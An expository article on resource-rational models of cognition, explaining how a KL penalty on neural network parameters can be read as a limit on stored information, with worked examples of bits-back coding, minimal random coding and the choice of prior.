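# Resource-rational inference: the KL penalty as a limit on what a model can store

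## Background: limited agents and the penalised objective

Resource-rational inference is a way to model learners that lack the memory, time or computing power to use everything they could know. The modeller states the limit, works out the best a learner could do within it, and compares that with what people actually do. Marcel Binz and Dominik Endres developed a version at the University of Marburg that limits storage. They and their colleagues train neural networks on a task with a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows with every bit by which the networks' parameters, the adjustable numbers inside them, depart from a starting assumption that favours simple solutions.

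*Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) begins with a person choosing between two films. Film A has the higher average rating on a website the person trusts. Film B has a known director and an Oscar. The person knows from experience that the rating is the best of the three cues. In the laboratory version, each option has four numerical cues. In each of ten rounds, the learner picks the option it expects to score higher on a hidden criterion, then finds out which one did.

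A learner with plenty of storage would keep one parameter per cue for the strength and direction of its relationship to the outcome. To choose between a new pair of options, it would multiply their difference on each cue by the matching parameter and add up the four products. The sign of the total determines its choice, and the size of the total relative to the noise in the outcomes determines its confidence. A learner that does this by Bayesian inference, with all the available information and no limit on resources, is an ideal observer.

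Someone who can store only a little might remember just the rating and choose film A. Or they might count all the cues equally and choose film B, by two cues to one. Both are heuristics, simple rules that ignore part of the available information, and each needs one parameter, whereas the ideal observer needs one for every cue. Because the two heuristics favour different films, a learner with room for only one needs a reason to choose it over the other.

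### Rational behaviour under a limit

The idea that an agent's limits can be part of what "rational" means goes back to Herbert Simon. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* set out to replace "economic man", who knows nearly everything relevant and can compute the best option, with an agent that has the information and computing capacity of real organisms. Simon argued that limits on computation can enter the definition of a rational choice in the same way as an animal's top speed does. In his examples, the agent stops searching once it finds an acceptable option. The seller of a house sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer above it. A chess player looks for a move that leads to a clearly won position and does not ask whether a better one exists. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ legal variations; in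 two positions that he tried, this kind of search left fewer than a hundred to examine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* dates the term "bounded rationality" to 1957.

Economists soon read Simon's idea of settling for good enough as maximisation subject to constraints, which is a different thing. Simon had already considered this approach in 1955. He wrote that if an agent could measure the cost of searching in the same units as the pay-off, one could rank its options by a weighted sum of the two and speak of an optimal amount of persistence, but he objected that the agent does not in general know these costs. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) presented two ways to build usable models: keep the optimum and simplify the problem until someone can compute it, or give up the optimum and keep more of the real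 world. Resource-rational modelling keeps the optimum and includes the agent's limit in the problem. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* describes resource-rational thought as balancing the utility of one's actions against the cost of the computations that select them. In *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, Binz and Endres (2019) used this idea with storage as the cost.

### Parameters as probability distributions

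To penalise a learner for storing parameters, a modeller first needs to describe how precisely the learner stores them. Modellers usually do this with a probability distribution over the values the parameters might take, because a single exact number cannot express uncertainty such as "about one, but I'm not sure".

Suppose the learner has one cue, and its parameter has two possible values. Under one value, the option with more of the cue wins nine times in ten, and under the other, it wins one time in ten. Before the first round, the learner has no reason to favour either value, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. This distribution over parameter values before any training is the prior, written p.

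Then a round takes place, and the option with more of the cue wins. The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability of the data under that value, which is 0.9 for "right way" and 0.1 for "wrong way". Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, giving 0.45 and 0.05, and then rescales these to sum to one. The result, 0.9 and 0.1, is the posterior, which is the learner's distribution over parameters after seeing the data.

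Over many rounds the likelihood is a product of many probabilities, and its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is easier to handle because the product becomes a sum. The log-likelihood measures how well a parameter value fits the data. It is zero if the parameter value gave probability 1 to everything that happened, and it becomes more negative as the data become less probable under that value. Its negative is a loss, where lower is better. For the single round above, with natural logarithms, "right way" has a loss of 0.105 and "wrong way" a loss of 2.303.

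### Entropy and KL divergence

Information theory measures uncertainty by the length of the messages needed to report outcomes. An ideal code gives an outcome of probability P a message of −log₂ P bits, so common outcomes get shorter messages than rare ones. A fair coin takes 1 bit per toss. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads takes 0.152 bits and tails 3.322, for an average of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per toss. This average is the coin's entropy. A single message must be a whole number of bits long, but a code that combines many tosses can fit a thousand of them into about 469 bits on average. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, on which Binz (2021) builds the account of coding in *Principles of Human Learning*, shows that no code can have a shorter average length without losing information.

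Now take the same biased coin, call it q, and record its tosses with the code designed for a fair coin, p. Every toss costs 1 bit, which is 0.531 bits more than necessary. That excess is the KL divergence from q to p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log [ q(x) / p(x) ]

The sum runs over the possible outcomes x. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats, the unit most machine-learning work uses. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so 0.531 bits is 0.368 nats.

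The order of the two distributions matters. Recording tosses of the fair coin in the code for the biased one takes 0.5 × 0.152 + 0.5 × 3.322 = 1.737 bits per toss, an excess of 0.737 bits, compared with 0.531 bits for the reverse. If one coin is two-headed, recording its tosses in the fair coin's code uses 1 bit per toss more than necessary. Tosses of a fair coin can't be recorded in the two-headed coin's code, because it has no message for tails, so the divergence in that direction is infinite.

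The divergence is never negative, because no code is shorter on average than the one made for the source. Since ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, we have −KL(q‖p) = Σ q ln(p/q) ≤ Σ q (p/q − 1) = Σ p − Σ q, which is at most zero because q sums to one and p to at most one. The divergence is zero only when q and p are the same.

The parameters of real models take continuous values, and the sum becomes an integral. For bell-shaped (normal) distributions the integral has a simple answer. If p has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and q has mean m and standard deviation s, then

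KL(q‖p) = ½ (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²) nats

If the learner's distribution for a parameter has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the KL penalty is 0.82 nats. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 raises the penalty to 2.31 nats. Keeping it at 0.5 and moving the mean to 2 gives nearly the same penalty, 2.32 nats. The penalty therefore grows as the learner makes its estimate more precise than the prior or moves it further from the prior mean, and it is zero for a parameter whose distribution matches the prior. When p and q both treat the parameters as independent, the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each parameter.

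### The penalised objective

The learner's problem now fits into one expression. Write θ for the parameters and q for the parameter distribution that training produces. Training looks for the q that minimises

E_q [ loss(θ) ] + β · KL(q‖p)

The first term is the expected loss, the average over parameter values drawn from q of a loss that is usually the negative log-likelihood. The second is the KL divergence of q from the prior p, multiplied by the penalty weight β. This weight is the reduction in expected loss needed to justify one more nat of KL. A larger β penalises departures from the prior more heavily, so the model stores less information.

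The one-cue learner is small enough to work through by hand. Its prior is the fair coin from the last section, and its posterior is the biased coin. With β = 1 and all figures in nats, three candidates for q compare as follows.

| Parameter distribution q (right way, wrong way) | Expected loss | KL(q‖p) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the prior (0.5, 0.5) | 1.204 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Move to the posterior (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.69 |
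| Become certain (1, 0) | 0.105 | 0.693 | 0.80 |

A q that is certain fits the one observed round best, but its KL is a full bit, and its improvement in fit over the posterior is too small to offset the extra KL. The posterior has the lowest total of any q. Doubling β to 2 moves the best q back towards the prior, to 0.75 and 0.25.

It is no accident that the posterior wins at β = 1. With a log-likelihood loss, that setting gives ordinary variational Bayesian inference. Exact Bayesian inference has to divide by the total probability of the data, summed over every value the parameters could take, and for a neural network with thousands of parameters nobody can compute that sum. Variational inference avoids it by picking a manageable family of distributions, such as independent normals, and searching for the member with the smallest KL divergence from the true posterior. Substituting Bayes'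 theorem into the objective shows that the two searches are the same:

E_q [ −ln p(data|θ) ] + KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖posterior) − ln p(data)

The last term does not depend on q, so minimising the left side also brings q as close to the posterior as the family allows. If the family contains the posterior, as in the one-cue case, the divergence on the right is zero at the minimum and the total is −ln p(data), here −ln 0.5 = 0.693. The negative of the left side is called the "evidence lower bound" in machine learning because KL is never negative, which means the bound cannot exceed ln p(data).

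Binz and Endres reverse the signs of the objective and maximise it, while Binz and colleagues minimise it and label its two terms "performance" and "description length". Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the parameters under an agreed code. In both studies θ is the full set of parameters of a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from round to round, rather than the few numbers a learner keeps about films or cues. The researchers train the network on many related tasks, a procedure called meta-learning, until it can learn a new task from its running memory with its parameters frozen. In the four-cue problem, the network reads each round's cues and result and estimates how much each cue matters. The penalty therefore applies to the learning procedure, which the network carries from one task to the next, and not to what it learns about the two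 options in the current task. Binz and colleagues interpret the penalty as the storage needed for the algorithm that works out which decision strategy to use.

### What the objective leaves open

The formula alone doesn't show why KL should count as storage. The coin example was about messages, and a network in a computer takes up the same amount of memory whatever its KL divergence. Binz and Endres note that the KL term determines how far the parameters could be compressed in theory, so the limit on their models applies to a hypothetical minimum of storage. The link from message length to memory rests on a coding argument by Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp.

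In this work the modeller chooses the prior p. Binz and Endres chose one that pushes parameters towards zero, so that a network with little experience computes something simple. A different prior would give a low penalty to different solutions. Binz and colleagues treat β as a free parameter and fit it to the choices of the people they study. This lets the model account for individual differences, but also gives it some freedom to match behaviour that has nothing to do with storage.

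A solution to the objective is "rational" in the sense that it is optimal for a particular family of tasks, given a prior and a penalty weight. Simon's objection applies to the weight, because a person has no obvious way of knowing what a nat of memory is worth. Binz and Endres respond by narrowing the claim. They test whether people's choices look like solutions to the objective, and do not try to explain how a brain would arrive at one.

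## Why the KL penalty counts stored information

Reading the KL penalty as storage requires a message that carries the parameters and whose length equals the KL divergence. Hinton and van Camp (1993) constructed one in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, where "weights" means parameters. They wanted to stop networks with many parameters from fitting the noise in a small set of examples, not to model people. They reasoned that a network generalises well if its parameters hold much less information than the correct answers in its training examples.

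In their argument, a sender has a set of examples with inputs and correct outputs, and a receiver has only the inputs. The sender trains a network of a design both have agreed on, then transmits its parameters and, for each example, the difference between the network's output and the correct one. The receiver runs the network and uses these differences to correct its outputs exactly. More finely tuned parameters make the corrections shorter but take more bits to send. Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed, the best model is the one with the shortest total message.

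A simple way to send a parameter is to round it to a grid and code it with a normal distribution centred on zero. The message length then rises with the square of the parameter, which gives the already common penalty on squared parameters. Hinton and van Camp called this scheme "a terrible waste of bits", because it sends every parameter to the same precision, including those whose exact value hardly affects the outputs. They proposed that the sender keep a distribution q for each parameter, which is wider for parameters that need less precision.

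### Getting bits back

The bits-back argument shows that sending a distribution can take fewer bits than sending a number, even though a distribution has both a mean and a standard deviation. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the idea to work by Wallace in 1990, three years before Hinton and van Camp applied it to neural networks. For a single parameter, the argument goes as follows.

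1. Sender and receiver agree on the prior p, the design of the network and the training algorithm.
2. The sender trains the network on the examples and obtains q.
3. The sender draws one value θ from q, rounded to a fine grid with spacing t. To make the draw, the sender reads from a string of random bits. A value with probability t·q(θ) uses up −log₂(t·q(θ)) of them.
4. The sender transmits θ in the code built for p, which takes −log₂(t·p(θ)) bits.
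5. The sender transmits the corrections for a network that uses θ.
6. The receiver now has the correct outputs, and so has everything the sender trained on. The receiver runs the same training algorithm, obtains the same q, and works out from q and θ which random bits the sender read in step 3.

The string in step 3 can be a second message, such as part of a compressed file, because well-compressed data look random. The receiver has obtained that message at no extra cost, so its length comes off the bill. The net length for the parameter is

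−log₂(t·p(θ)) + log₂(t·q(θ)) = log₂ [ q(θ) / p(θ) ]

The grid spacing cancels. Averaged over draws from q, the result is KL(q‖p).

Take the earlier example of a normal q with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where the penalty was 2.31 nats, or 3.33 bits. The same figure comes out of the sender's accounts, whatever the grid:

| Grid spacing t | Bits sent for the parameter | Bits returned | Net cost in bits |
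|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.70 | 5.37 | 3.33 |
| 0.001 | 12.02 | 8.69 | 3.33 |
| 0.000001 | 21.99 | 18.66 | 3.33 |

A finer grid makes the message longer, but the sender also uses that many more random bits to choose a point on the grid. If q equals p, the number of bits returned equals the number sent, so the net message length for the parameter is zero. This makes sense because the receiver could have drawn the parameter from p without any message.

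Specifying the parameter more precisely takes more bits. Each tenfold cut in the standard deviation of q adds about 3.32 bits, so the parameter takes 6.64 bits at 0.01 and 9.97 bits at 0.001. A sender who insists on one exact value makes no random draw and so recovers no bits. The net total is then the full amount in the "bits sent" column, which grows without limit as the grid becomes finer.

After one round, the one-cue learner of the previous section has a q that gives probability 0.9 to one of its two parameter values and 0.1 to the other. Naming one of two values that the prior makes equally probable takes 1 bit, and the draw from q returns 0.469 bits. Sending the result of the round with the drawn value takes another 0.469 bits on average. The whole message therefore has a net length of exactly 1 bit, the same as telling the result directly to someone who thinks a win and a loss equally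 likely. The scheme wastes no bits because q is the Bayesian posterior here. The two terms of the objective add up to the length of one message only at β = 1, but the KL term on its own still gives the net length of the parameters at other penalty weights.

Hinton and van Camp tried the method on a network with 521 parameters that predicted how effective a peptide molecule was from 128 measurements. They trained it on 105 molecules and measured its error on 420 new ones, relative to the error from always guessing the average. The relative error was 0.967 without a penalty, 0.286 with the KL penalty and 0.317 with a carefully tuned penalty on squared parameters.

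They had to start the penalty at a twentieth of its full strength and raise it in stages to get that result. When they used full strength from the start, training soon produced a network whose parameters held almost no information and which predicted the average for every molecule. This network had the shortest total description of any they found, which they called "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of coding parameters. So the solution with the shortest description need not be useful. With only 105 examples, a better network's more accurate predictions may not have saved enough bits to offset the extra bits needed to describe its parameters. They also fitted the prior itself during training, as a mixture of five normal distributions, and did not count the bits needed to send it.

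### Storing the parameters without the data

The refund in step 6 requires the receiver to have the correct outputs. This is a problem for the storage reading, because a learner that keeps a strategy and forgets the examples cannot reconstruct q. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) notes that the KL divergence is a coding length for the parameters only if the sender encodes them together with the dataset. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) had already raised this problem and presented a code that avoids it.

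Their minimal random coding replaces the refund with a shared random number generator. The sender and receiver start it from the same seed, so both can produce the same endless list of draws from the prior p. The sender, who also has q, looks at the first K draws, where K is e raised to the KL divergence in nats, and picks one with probability proportional to q(θ)/p(θ). The message is that draw's position in the list, which takes ln K nats to encode, equal to the KL divergence. The receiver runs the generator up to that position and recovers the parameter without seeing any examples.

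For the parameter with a KL divergence of 2.31 nats, K is about 10, and sending a position from 1 to 10 takes 3.32 bits. Ten draws are barely enough, because a draw from the prior lands within 0.1 of the target mean only about one time in twenty. A list of ten contains 0.5 such values on average, so the sender will often have to choose one further away. With three more bits, the list has 80 draws and about four values within that range. Havasi and colleagues prove that the error falls quickly as the sender allows a few nats beyond the KL divergence, and in their experiments the method already worked well without the extra nats.

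The list is too long to use in practice. For a network with a KL divergence of 1,000 nats, K has 435 digits. Havasi and colleagues therefore randomly split the parameters into blocks, each with a small budget. A budget of 16 bits needs a list of 65,536 draws. During training, they adjusted a separate penalty weight for each block until its KL divergence met the budget. After coding each block, they trained the remaining blocks further to make up for a poor draw.

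With this method they compressed LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, from 1,720 kilobytes to 3.03, with a test error of 0.69% instead of 0.7%. They compressed VGG-16, a larger network for photographs, from 60 megabytes to 384 kilobytes, with an error of 6.57% instead of 6.5%. Part of the saving came from a separate technique that forces groups of parameters to share values, which improved compression about 1.5-fold. Even so, the method can produce a file close to the length given by the KL divergence.

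Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the KL divergence as the number of bits required to store a network's parameters, citing both codes. They drop the penalty weight and instead cap the divergence at a storage budget C.

### What the parameters retain of the data

Storage can also mean how much you can learn about the training data from the parameters. Mutual information measures this. It is the average amount of information, in nats or bits, that you gain about one quantity by learning the value of another, and it is zero when the two are independent.

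Training on a dataset D produces a distribution q_D over the parameters. Averaging q_D over all the datasets the learner might have seen gives q̄. The mutual information between data and parameters, I(data; parameters), is the average over datasets of KL(q_D‖q̄). If training produced the same distribution for every dataset, each q_D would equal q̄ and the mutual information would be zero.

The penalty uses the prior p in place of q̄. To see how the two are related, multiply and divide by q̄ inside the logarithm:

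E_D [ KL(q_D‖p) ] = E_D [ Σ q_D ln(q_D/q̄) ] + E_D [ Σ q_D ln(q̄/p) ]

The first term on the right is the mutual information. In the second, ln(q̄/p) does not depend on the dataset, so averaging over datasets simply turns q_D into q̄:

E_D [ KL(q_D‖p) ] = I(data; parameters) + KL(q̄‖p)

In *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds*, Khribch and Alquier (2024) use this identity, which they credit to Catoni (2007), to show how quickly statistical estimates approach the truth. Achille and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the parameters of neural networks.

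A KL divergence is never negative, so the average penalty is at least as large as the mutual information. A learner whose penalty averages 100 nats retains at most 100 nats of information about its data. The average penalty equals the mutual information when the prior equals q̄.

Suppose that, for the one-cue learner, the option with more of the cue is equally likely to win or lose the first round. After a win, q is (0.9, 0.1), and after a loss it is (0.1, 0.9). The penalty is 0.531 bits in both cases, and all of it is mutual information because the two values of q average to (0.5, 0.5), the same as the prior.

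With a prior of (0.8, 0.2), the same two distributions give a penalty of 0.053 bits after a win and 1.653 bits after a loss, an average of 0.853 bits. The parameters store no more information about the round than before. The extra 0.322 bits are KL(q̄‖p), which arises because the prior does not match the learner's average distribution. The penalty after a win is only a tenth of the mutual information. The penalty is therefore an upper bound on the mutual information only when averaged over datasets, and the penalty from a single training run can be well below it.

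Mutual information also limits how short a code can be. In minimal random coding, the receiver learns about the data only through the message, so the receiver's parameters cannot hold more information about the data than the message does. The message therefore cannot be shorter, on average, than the mutual information between the data and the parameters. Havasi and colleagues assume that the prior equals q̄, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption, and this makes the minimum length equal to the average KL divergence. They cite a theorem by Harsha and colleagues that some code comes within a small margin of this minimum, and that the margin grows only with the logarithm of the length.

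Nobody can compute q̄ for a real network, because that would require training it on every dataset it might have been given. The modeller therefore has to choose a prior and accept some slack. In the models of Binz and colleagues, the slack is probably most of the penalty. Two networks that meta-learn from different samples of the same family of tasks should end up with similar strategies, so their parameters reveal little about which tasks each was trained on. The mutual information is then small, while the KL divergence from a prior that favours simple solutions can be large. In these models, the penalty mostly measures how many bits it takes, starting from the prior, to describe the strategy that suits the family.

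What the KL penalty measures depends on the prior. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) bounds the information in a network's parameters with a log-uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of a parameter's size. The probabilities under this prior add up to infinity, so the bound contains an arbitrary constant and can rank two networks without giving an absolute number of bits for either. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) shows that a prior covering all computable distributions turns the KL term into Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the parameters.

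### What the limit leaves out

The limit in these models applies to what Binz and Endres call "a hypothetical lower bound on their storage capacity", not to the size of the network's file. If q is a normal distribution for each parameter, training has to keep a mean and a standard deviation for every one, twice as many numbers as an ordinary network needs. The file shrinks only when someone runs an encoder such as that of Havasi and colleagues.

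The penalty also doesn't count computation. Minimal random coding gives a short message, but only after a search whose length grows exponentially with the KL divergence, and bits-back coding requires the receiver to repeat the training. An agent that is short of time as well as memory could not use either code without modification.

The account depends on noise in the parameters. An ordinary trained network has one exact value for each parameter, and if that value can be any real number, it has no finite description length, as in the one-parameter example. Khribch and Alquier note that an exact estimate often has infinite mutual information with its data, so they analyse a small neighbourhood around the estimate instead. Achille and colleagues make the same point about networks, and add noise to the trained parameters to measure how much each can change before performance drops. Binz and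 Endres add the noise during training, drawing new parameters from q at the start of every game, so their networks have to play well with any likely draw.

Computers round numbers, so an ordinary network fits in a finite file, but the size of that file is a poor measure of what the network has learned. Blier and Ollivier (2018) note in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that a million parameters at the usual 32 bits each take 32 million bits. The labels of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset with ten categories, take only 166,000 bits.

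### How tight the count is in practice

Blier and Ollivier tested how well the KL penalty works as a code for real networks. The sender and receiver both have the images, and the sender must transmit the labels. Without learning, each label takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. They compared this baseline with the variational code, which is the bits-back scheme with normal distributions, and with a sequential code that never sends parameters.

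In the sequential code, the sender transmits the first few labels uncompressed. The sender and receiver then train the same network on those labels, with the same random seed, and use its predictions to code the next batch. They repeat this, retraining each time on everything sent so far. Labels that the network predicts well take very few bits. The code lengths for CIFAR-10 and for the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST were as follows, in thousands of bits (kbits), including the bits for the model.

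| Code | MNIST length | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 length | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Sequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The paper gives two sets of variational figures, and these are the better set. The other, in the running text, has 24.1 kbits for MNIST and lower accuracies. With either set, the sequential code was less than a fifth as long as the variational code on MNIST and about half as long on CIFAR-10. This was surprising because variational training directly minimises its own code length and sequential coding doesn't.

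Blier and Ollivier suggested three possible causes. The optimiser may fail to find the best q. The true posterior may not look like a set of independent normal distributions, in which case even the best q matches it badly. Or the exact Bayesian code may itself be long, perhaps because large models predict badly when they have seen little data. They thought the choice of prior was unlikely to be the cause, because they had tried several with similar results.

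The comparison weakens the storage reading in one respect. The reported KL divergence belongs to the particular q that training found, within a family chosen for convenience. Another network that behaves equally well might have a much shorter description, so this value is better read as an upper limit on the storage a strategy needs. But the sequential code can't replace the KL divergence as a measure of storage, because its receiver gets the trained network only by keeping all the images and repeating the training, which an agent that no longer has its past inputs can't do.

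Another of Blier and Ollivier's experiments supports the storage reading. They trained a network on MNIST digits with random labels, which an ordinary network can memorise even though they contain nothing to learn. Under the variational objective, the KL term went to zero, and the total message length settled at the number of bits needed to send the labels with no model. With the true labels, the message was much shorter, and the parameters accounted for about half of it. The network therefore stored regularities that saved more bits than they took up and stored no noise, as expected if the KL term penalises storage.

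Later work kept using the variational code but gave more reasons to distrust the absolute code length it gives. The 384-kilobyte file for VGG-16 compresses the network very well, but at about 3,000 kbits it is still some eighteen times as long as a code that sends every CIFAR-10 label with no model. Achille and colleagues observe that describing the parameters of a typical deep network takes far more bits than describing the labels, so they emphasize how the length changes as β changes. This suits resource-rational models, which mostly compare networks trained under stricter and looser limits. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses the KL term, justified by bits-back, to measure the complexity of small classifiers that researchers train to find out what a larger network represents.

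The clearest evidence on the optimiser comes from *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Training from random parameters with the variational objective produced a network with a KL divergence of 2.8 million bits. It was right on all the training strings but on only 60.4% of the test strings, which differed in length from the training strings. The researchers then built a solution by hand and trained it with the same objective. Its KL divergence was about 870 bits, and it was right on strings of every length.

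The short description existed and scored better on the objective, but the standard optimiser did not find it. In a smaller network on a simpler task, Shaw and colleagues traced part of the problem to the prior, which they fitted during training. The prior collapsed into a single broad peak, while the hand-built solution used several narrow ones.

This matters for any claim that a trained network makes the best use of limited storage, since the claim assumes that training came close to the optimum. Binz and Endres trained ten networks at each setting, which shows how much the results vary between runs but not how far all ten might be from the best solution. Their recurrent networks are much smaller than most transformers, and the gap between the trained and best solutions may be smaller too, but a hand-built solution of the kind Shaw and colleagues used would allow a direct check.

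## The prior decides what counts as simple

The length of a message depends on its code as well as its content, and the prior p supplies the code for a network's parameters. A solution has a low KL penalty when p makes it probable, and in these models "simple" means only that. Binz notes that the bits-back argument, which justifies counting KL as storage, holds for any prior that the sender and receiver both know. The modeller therefore needs some other reason to prefer one prior to another.

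### A normal prior and a prior with a spike at zero

The standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is the obvious choice of prior, but a poor one if a network that stores little is supposed to do little. Under this prior, a parameter's KL is zero when its q is also a standard normal. A network that stores no information therefore draws a fresh random value for every parameter and computes whatever function results. Holding a parameter close to zero takes information. A q with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 has a KL of 4.11 nats, compared with 2.31 nats for a q with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1.

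A spike-and-slab prior makes zeros cheap. Suppose it puts 99% of its probability on exactly zero (the spike) and spreads the other 1% as a standard normal (the slab). A parameter that training switches off has all of its q on zero and costs ln(1/0.99) = 0.01 nats. For a parameter in use, the prior density is 0.01 times the slab's, so its cost is

ln(1/0.01) + KL(q‖slab) = 4.6 nats + the cost of its value

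For a value of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, that comes to 6.9 nats. The two priors rank the same two networks in opposite orders. In the table, each parameter in use has that value and standard deviation. A parameter that is off is exactly zero under the spike-and-slab prior, and has a standard deviation of 0.01 around zero under the normal prior.

| Network with 1,000 parameters | Normal prior (nats) | Spike-and-slab prior (nats) |
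|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 in use | 2,308 | 6,913 |
| 10 in use, 990 off | 4,087 | 79 |

During training with penalty weight β, keeping such a parameter in use improves the objective only if it lowers the expected loss by more than about 6.9 × β nats. The rest go to zero. Each parameter multiplies the signal along one connection between two units of the network, so a connection whose parameter is zero carries nothing and can be deleted. Once every connection leading from a cue is gone, the output can't depend on that cue. If all the connections are deleted, the network of Binz and colleagues estimates the strength of every cue as zero and gives each option a probability of one half, whatever it has observed.

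### The group horseshoe

Gradient-based training changes parameters in small steps, which suits smooth functions better than on-off choices. Binz and Endres therefore used a group horseshoe prior in 2019, which they describe as a continuous relaxation of the spike-and-slab. It builds each parameter θᵢⱼ as a product of three random numbers:

s ~ C⁺(0, 10⁻⁵),  z̃ᵢ ~ C⁺(0, 1),  θ̃ᵢⱼ ~ N(0, 1)

θᵢⱼ = θ̃ᵢⱼ · z̃ᵢ · s

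All the parameters share the global scale s. The parameters in group i, such as the connections of one unit, also share the scale z̃ᵢ. N(0, 1) is the standard normal distribution. C⁺(0, a) is the half-Cauchy distribution, which produces positive numbers, half of them below a. It has a long tail, and the probability of exceeding a number x much larger than a is about 2a/(πx).

A typical parameter under this prior has a size of about 10⁻⁵, which is effectively zero. For a group to have parameters of ordinary size, z̃ᵢ has to reach about 10⁵. This has a prior probability of 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, so the smallest KL penalty for a q that keeps z̃ᵢ above 10⁵ is 12 nats. If z̃ᵢ had a normal prior instead, the minimum would be about five billion nats, and every group would stay near zero.

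The group adds the 12 nats to the KL penalty once, however many members it has. Under the spike-and-slab prior, a group of 128 connections would add 4.6 nats per connection, or 589 in total, before counting the nats for their values. The horseshoe therefore favours networks that use a few units fully over networks that spread the same number of connections across many units. With no experience, nearly all the parameters stay near zero, which is why Binz and Endres say the prior favours simple functions.

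### The log-uniform prior

The later models instead use a variational dropout prior, specified in the appendices of the two 2022 papers, by Binz and colleagues and by Binz and Schulz. Dropout is a training method that multiplies signals inside a network by random noise, which makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in its data. Variational dropout makes this noise part of q. Under q, each parameter has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance αμ², so α measures the noise relative to the size of the parameter.

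The prior that goes with it is log-uniform: p(|θ|) is proportional to 1/|θ|. It gives the same probability to every tenfold range of sizes, so a size between 0.001 and 0.01 is as probable as one between 10 and 100. As Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, explain, this is the only prior under which the KL divergence depends on α alone and not on μ. No exact elementary formula exists, and both 2022 papers use an approximation by Molchanov and colleagues:

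KL ≈ −0.636 · S(1.873 + 1.487 ln α) + ½ ln(1 + 1/α) + constant

Here S is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. If the constant is set so that the penalty falls to zero as α grows without limit, a parameter of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a penalty of 2.94 nats, and so does a parameter of 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Under the standard normal prior, the second penalty would be about 5,047 nats. Under the log-uniform prior, reducing the noise from a tenth to a hundredth of the parameter's size raises the penalty to 5.24 nats, an increase of ln 10. The penalty therefore depends on how many significant digits the parameter needs, not on its size.

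Binz explains how the penalty switches parameters off. It pushes up the relative noise α, and large relative noise damages performance. The network can escape this damage only by moving the means of its unimportant parameters to zero. According to the formula that Hron and colleagues derive, the penalty is at its lowest for any standard deviation when the mean is exactly zero, so the noise can also shrink toward zero without increasing the penalty.

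Binz chooses priors of this kind because they have worked well in many types of neural network and because there is evidence that sparsity matters in the brain. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because the neuroscience papers he cites are about sparse activity, where few neurons fire at once. A brain could have sparse activity even with dense connections.

### Lengths without a zero point

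A code can give each outcome a message of −log₂ P bits only if the probabilities P sum to at most one. The log-uniform prior, whose density is c/|θ| for some constant c, is improper because its probabilities sum to infinity. No code has the message lengths it implies, so the bits-back argument doesn't strictly apply to it.

The KL divergence under this prior contains the term −ln c for every parameter, and nothing determines c. These terms cancel when we subtract the KLs of two networks with the same number of parameters, so we can say that one needs 900 nats more than the other. But whether a network needs 1,000 nats, or ten times as many as another, depends on the value we choose for c.

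Binz and Schulz set storage budgets from 1 to 10,000 nats. Their network has a layer of 128 gated recurrent units, whose recurrent connections alone have 49,152 parameters, so even the largest budget allows only about 0.2 nats per parameter. Changing −ln c by that amount would shift every description length by as much as the whole range of budgets. The budgets make sense as distances above the network of the same design with the shortest description. Their order and the gaps between them then don't depend on c. Binz and Schulz's plot of exploration strategies against description length is less reliable, because it uses a logarithmic axis and its shape depends on where zero lies.

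Hron and colleagues go further and argue that the method is not Bayesian at all. Bayes' theorem divides by the total probability of the data, which is usually infinite here because the prior puts infinite probability around zero and a network with one parameter at zero still gives the data some probability. There is then no posterior for q to approximate. They conclude that neither Bayesian inference nor minimum description length can explain why the method removes so many parameters. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017) contains an earlier version of the argument.

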